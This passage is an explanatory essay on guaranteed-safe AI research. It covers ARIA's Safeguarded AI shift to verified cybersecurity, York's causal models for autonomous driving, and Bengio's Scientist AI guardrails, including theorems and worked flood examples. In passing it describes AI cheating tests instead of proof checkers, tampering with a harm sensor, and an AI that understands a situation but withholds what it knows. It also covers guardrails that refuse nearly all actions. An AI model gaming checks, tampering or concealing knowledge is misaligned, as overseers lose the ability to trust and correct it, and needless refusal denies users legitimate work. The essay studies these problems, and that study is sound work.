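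ARIA later also dropped a planned funding call for applications to physical systems. The call was meant to demonstrate a safer way to give people access to high-risk AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, explains that rapid progress in AI had falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

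The new thesis came out in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools that help AI agents write and check mathematical models. An international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

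The technical case for using verified software in cybersecurity is strong. An earlier American programme built verified software that withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The problem was the amount of labour this took, which AI could reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between parts of the power grid or water system that now run over the internet. He noted that an AI finds it harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

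ARIA has postponed or narrowed the parts of its original plan that went further into the physical world. Neither of its reasons is that world models proved impossible to build, but cybersecurity is much closer to digital electronics than to a hospital ward, because a program's code has an exact meaning that engineers can write down. The physical-world projects ARIA had already funded continue. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and used what it learned to model those supply chains mathematically, which is the kind of work a level 3 model requires.

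Ammann hopes to move later to energy, transport and medical devices, and to scientific models of epidemics, ecosystems and the economy. For the scientific models, she writes, verification may have to establish consistency instead of correctness, because the causal structure is uncertain. A proof of consistency would show that the parts of an epidemic model don't contradict each other, which is useful when several teams contribute to it. But a consistent model can still be wrong, as the cardiologists' account of extra heartbeats was.

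She also expects human judgement to become concentrated in fewer places. As AI does more of the proving, people mainly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is funding tools that show auditors hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The programme ends in late 2027, and its listed open questions still include how quickly the method can expand from cybersecurity to other fields.

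### Causal world models for self-driving cars

In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (2026), Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues at the University of York propose a form that an audited causal model could take for autonomous systems. Their models state the conditions under which a system can operate safely, combining logical rules, probabilities and causal links in a form that both people and machines can check. They illustrate the method with autonomous driving, using the models to analyse hazards and work out safety requirements.

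In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains why she thinks causal structure is necessary. The world models that most AI developers build predict what is likely to happen next. Someone vouching for a car needs to know what would happen if visibility got worse, and patterns in past data may not reveal this. Suppose a company has tested its car in fog only on quiet roads. The data may show hardly any more collisions in fog than in sunshine, for the same reason that asthma looked harmless in the pneumonia data.

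A causal model breaks the question into steps that an engineer can check. Fog shortens the distance d at which the car detects an obstacle, and the car has to be able to stop within that distance. With the braking figures from the pedestrian example, its speed v must satisfy

0.5v + v²/10 ≤ d

If the car can detect obstacles at 50 metres, it may travel at 20 metres per second. If fog cuts the detection range to 15 metres, the car must slow to 10 metres per second. This gives the engineer a requirement that covers fog the car has never driven in, and a condition the car can monitor while it drives. These speeds assume a braking rate that does not hold on ice.

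The requirement also depends on fog being the cause of the shorter detection distance. Mud on the camera also shortens it, even on a clear day, and if the model calculates d from the weather alone, the car would continue at full speed. An engineer who thinks of this can add mud to the model or have the car measure its detection distance directly, which covers mud, fog and anything else that shortens it. Measuring the distance does not help if the camera captures a pedestrian clearly at 50 metres but the software classifies them as a shadow.

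## Scientist AI: weighing many readable theories instead of trusting one

The driving model from York contains one theory of fog and braking, and the engineer checking it has to notice for herself that it leaves out mud. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-authored the proposal for guaranteed safe AI, wants a system that keeps many theories at once and weighs them by how well they explain the data. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

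*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called *Scientist AI*. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning that it answers questions but does not pursue goals. Its world model generates theories to explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Scientists could use it for research, including research on safer AI. It could also serve as a *guardrail*, which estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit people have set.

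An expert who approves a single readable theory may approve the wrong one, as cardiologists did with extra heartbeats. Keeping rival theories is meant to reduce this risk. The expert then doesn't have to pick the right theory, only make sure that it is among the candidates and has more than a negligible weight.

### Two theories of one valley

Suppose the AI that operates the dam above the town proposes keeping the sluices shut tomorrow to store water, although forecasters expect 150 mm of rain. A hydrologist has two theories of the valley:

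- *Steady soil*: 60% of the rain runs off into the river, however much falls.
- *Saturated soil*: 60% runs off up to 100 mm a day, and all the rain beyond that runs off.

The records contain no day with more than 100 mm, so both theories fit them equally well. *Bayes' rule* says how to update the weight of each theory:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability that the theory gave to what happened

(The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the weights add up to 1.) Every past day had the same probability under both theories, so their weights still equal the *prior*, the weights they had before any data. Suppose the prior is 95% for steady soil, because that theory is simpler, and 5% for saturated soil. If the sluices stay shut, the chance of a flood is 1% under steady soil and 60% under saturated soil. The operators refuse any action with a flood risk above 5%.

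| Act on | Estimated chance of a flood | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite theory | 1% | Allow |
| The weighted average | 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 60% = 4% | Allow |
| The most pessimistic plausible theory | 60% | Refuse |

If the hydrologist had given saturated soil a weight of 10%, the average would be 6.9% and the operators would refuse. The records can't show which weight is right, so under the averaging rule the decision depends on her prior. The pessimistic rule is less sensitive to the exact weights, but it needs a cut-off for what counts as plausible. Otherwise one absurd theory, under which the town floods whatever anybody does, would block every action.

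Data from the new conditions would help quickly, but it would arrive only after the storm had hit the town. If 120 mm of rain falls in one day and the river rises by an amount that is 20 times as probable under the saturated-soil theory as under the others, that theory's weight rises from 5% to 51%.

### A bound on harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove theorems about the pessimistic rule in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They imagine a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote goes wrong if that person is in the minority. But the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's.

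Their simpler theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the true theory is among the candidates with a prior weight above zero, and that no two candidates make identical predictions about the observations. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than this theory's estimate. In the valley, the product is 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095 for steady soil and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 for saturated soil, so the guardrail uses the saturated-soil theory and refuses. It would switch to the steady-soil theory only if the weight of saturated soil fell below about 1.6%.

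However, the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. It also assumes an unchanging distribution, which excludes distribution shift. If the records contain no heavy storms, the two theories of the valley make identical predictions about the records.

The second theorem drops both of these assumptions. A theory now covers the whole sequence of observations, including any change in conditions along the way. Misleading data rarely lower the true theory's weight by much. Suppose the saturated-soil theory is true and has a prior weight of 0.05. Bengio and colleagues prove that one divided by the true theory's weight, which here starts at 20, never rises on average. The chance that it ever reaches 200, which would mean the weight had fallen to 0.005, is therefore at most 10%.

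The guardrail ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the theories it keeps

For a 90% guarantee in the valley, δ is 0.1 and α must be below 0.005. The guardrail then keeps the saturated-soil theory and refuses. But α depends on the prior weight of the true theory, and nobody knows which theory is true, so somebody has to guess how small that weight might be.

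The method also deals well with cheating by tampering with a sensor. Suppose that in one theory harm means something bad happened, and in another it means a sensor recorded something bad. While the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, however much data there is. If α is small enough, the guardrail very probably keeps both. It can then block the first attempt at tampering, provided that tampering counts as harm under the first theory.

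### The cost in refused actions

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features describe each arm, and a hidden list determines which features pay. The machine explodes and the game ends if a reward exceeds a threshold set at about the average reward of the best arm. The most profitable arms are therefore also the most dangerous. A game lasts at most 25 rounds. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory with equal prior weight.

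With α close to zero, the guardrail refused almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely refused and the machine often exploded. In between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions and sometimes the reverse. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a 90% guarantee only if α is below about 0.0001. At values that small, the guardrail presumably refuses almost everything.

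The limit on risk also matters. Even a guardrail given the true list allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

They list bounding this overcaution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One remedy they suggest is a mentor who demonstrates safe behaviour, which would bring the human expert back in another role.

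### When the true theory is missing

In the slot machine experiment, the 1,024 candidates always included the true theory. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing, in the simpler setting the weight settles on the candidates closest to it, meaning those over which the data favour the truth by the smallest average margin.

Suppose an upstream operator releases water on a quarter of all days, and each release floods a riverside footpath. There are only two candidate theories, with equal prior weights, and they put the chance of a release at 10% and 50%. After 200 days with 50 releases, the data are about 2,200 times as probable under the 10% theory, so its weight is 99.95%. For a 90% guarantee, α would be just under 0.05, so the guardrail drops the 50% theory. The guardrail's most pessimistic estimate is then 10%, although the true chance is 25%.

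A statistician could spot the problem, since the 10% theory predicts about 20 releases in 200 days, not 50. But she would need a separate check, because the weights only compare the candidate theories with each other. Even that check would miss an operator who has not yet opened his sluice, and if both theories ignore him, the more pessimistic one is still too optimistic.

This is usual in poorly formalised domains, and it can happen even in astronomy. Le Verrier could not have included general relativity among his candidate explanations for Mercury's motion, so weighing them more carefully would not have helped.

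One reply is to allow every theory that can be written down. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the correct model to be among the candidates. To support this, it allows theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, with a prior that strongly favours short ones. The correct theory is then much less likely to be missing, but it may start with almost no weight. If each extra bit of length halves the prior, a theory 100 bits longer than its rival starts with about 10⁻³⁰ of the rival's weight. To be sure of keeping it, the 2024 guardrail would need an even smaller α, and would then also keep a vast number of wild theories. Data can make up the difference only if the theories make different predictions about something in the records.

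### Greenblatt and Skalse on priors and ensembles

In the online discussion of the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, Greenblatt and Skalse also debated whether the Bayesian part of Bengio's plan is useful. Greenblatt was excited about finding readable theories that predict well, but thought the Bayesian part didn't add much. Skalse replied that a core advantage of Bayesian methods is that they handle out-of-distribution situations more gracefully, which he considered arguably as important as interpretability. Ordinary machine learning keeps a single hypothesis, even when several fit the training data. In one of his examples, a network trained to tell types of tank apart learns to tell night from day instead.

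Greenblatt asked how this differs from training an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same task. He argued that if five networks don't help, five samples from a Bayesian posterior (the weights given to theories after seeing the data) shouldn't either, and that a system that has to satisfy a million samples will never be able to do anything. He also thought everything depends on the prior. Most networks sampled using the prior implicit in neural networks would share the same false pattern, and if developers had a better prior, they could train an ordinary network to prefer the solutions it favours.

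In the concept-model experiments with coloured digits, for example, every network in an ensemble could have learned to rely on colour, and they would all have given the same wrong answers.

Skalse conceded that, with the neural-network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. He suggested it might still need fewer resources, come with provable guarantees, cope better with very improbable events, or have a prior that people can read and change. Greenblatt thought only the readable, editable prior would be useful, and that an ensemble of readable predictors would provide most of that benefit without a Bayesian method. He asked how exactly people would use samples from a posterior to improve behaviour in new conditions.

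The theorems about harm are one answer, because they use the weights to decide which theories the guardrail may ignore, and nobody has a comparable guarantee for five trained networks. But the theorems assume that the true theory has some prior weight, which Greenblatt doubts. If every theory with any weight relies on colour, the guarantee does not apply.

His objection about a million samples resembles the slot machine result with a small α. Skalse's answer was that people often need only partial hypotheses. The probability that a random building has any particular floor plan may be below one in a million, but the building almost certainly has a door and a roof. This is a good answer for many decisions, but the theorems need complete theories, and Bengio and colleagues list bounds for partial theories as an open problem.

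They also disagreed about how much depends on readability. Greenblatt was less worried about an AI that misunderstands a new situation than about one that understands it and doesn't report what it knows. He thought the hard part was finding out whether a theory implies harm, and that the rest would be easy once people could do that. Skalse pointed out that a black box could predict the variables in the definition of harm directly, so its answer would be easy to see, though people might not trust it.

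Greenblatt seems right that readability matters more for an expert. The hydrologist can add saturated soil to the candidates only because she can read them and see that they treat neither heavy rain nor clay properly. The weights become useful after that, when she suspects a theory is true but can't show it, because they let her suspicion count without her having to convince the operators.

### From theories to statements

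The 2026 design uses a neural network, the Predictor, instead of listing theories one by one. The Predictor estimates the probability of a statement in ordinary language, given other statements. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which averages over all the causal models. The training data presents most text as a record that somebody made a claim, so the network has to account for why people write what they do instead of imitating them. Another component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might matter, such as "the soil is saturated". The Predictor estimates their probabilities and averages over them.

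An expert can read these statements, but not a whole causal model. Bengio and colleagues admit that the network could encode beliefs it can't express in words.

The guardrail now also uses the average across theories instead of the most pessimistic one. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it. Suppose refusing to keep the sluices shut leaves a flood risk of 0.5%, while keeping them shut gives the average of 4%. The odds of a flood are then about eight times as high, so a limit on the increase could stop an action that an absolute limit of 5% would allow.

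The new safety theorem is about training, and it bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the guardrail to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If each error occurs in 1% of Predictors and the errors are independent, the share of Predictors that make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They call these numbers illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence is unlikely because a network that has learned one falsehood, such as that isolating people from their friends does no harm, could make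 thousands of these errors.

They argue that C should be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. Searching for dangerous Predictors could show that R is too large, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

The theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by what happens in the world. If the saturated-soil theory is true but has a posterior weight of only 5%, a perfect Predictor gives a 4% chance of a flood when the true chance is 60%, and it still meets the theorem's definition of honesty. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems don't settle whether the data are good enough for the posterior to capture the relevant hazards.

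Two of their requirements closely resemble the last two of the four conditions for expert checking: the candidates must include a correct model, and every mechanism behind a future event must already have operated in the past. The second is reasonable for the laws of physics, but on a hospital ward it holds only if the mechanism takes account of everything that might change, such as where doctors send patients with asthma.

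### What LawZero has built

LawZero started with about $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. Bengio said at the time that open-source models would be used to demonstrate the method, and that donors, governments or AI companies might then pay to train a system as large as the leading ones. The 2026 design instead rules out starting the Predictor from a pre-trained language model, except in comparison experiments.

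By late 2026, nobody had publicly demonstrated a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper specifies what converting text into records of claims must achieve, but doesn't give a complete algorithm for it. The research listed on LawZero's website includes a non-technical overview of the design and experiments on existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. These models could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activations, often with perfect accuracy. This is interesting for safety but doesn't test the Predictor.

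In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for AI agents such as Claude and Gemini. How many harmless actions the guardrail refuses will matter as much as how many harmful ones it stops, and so far the only published figures on that trade-off come from the slot machine.
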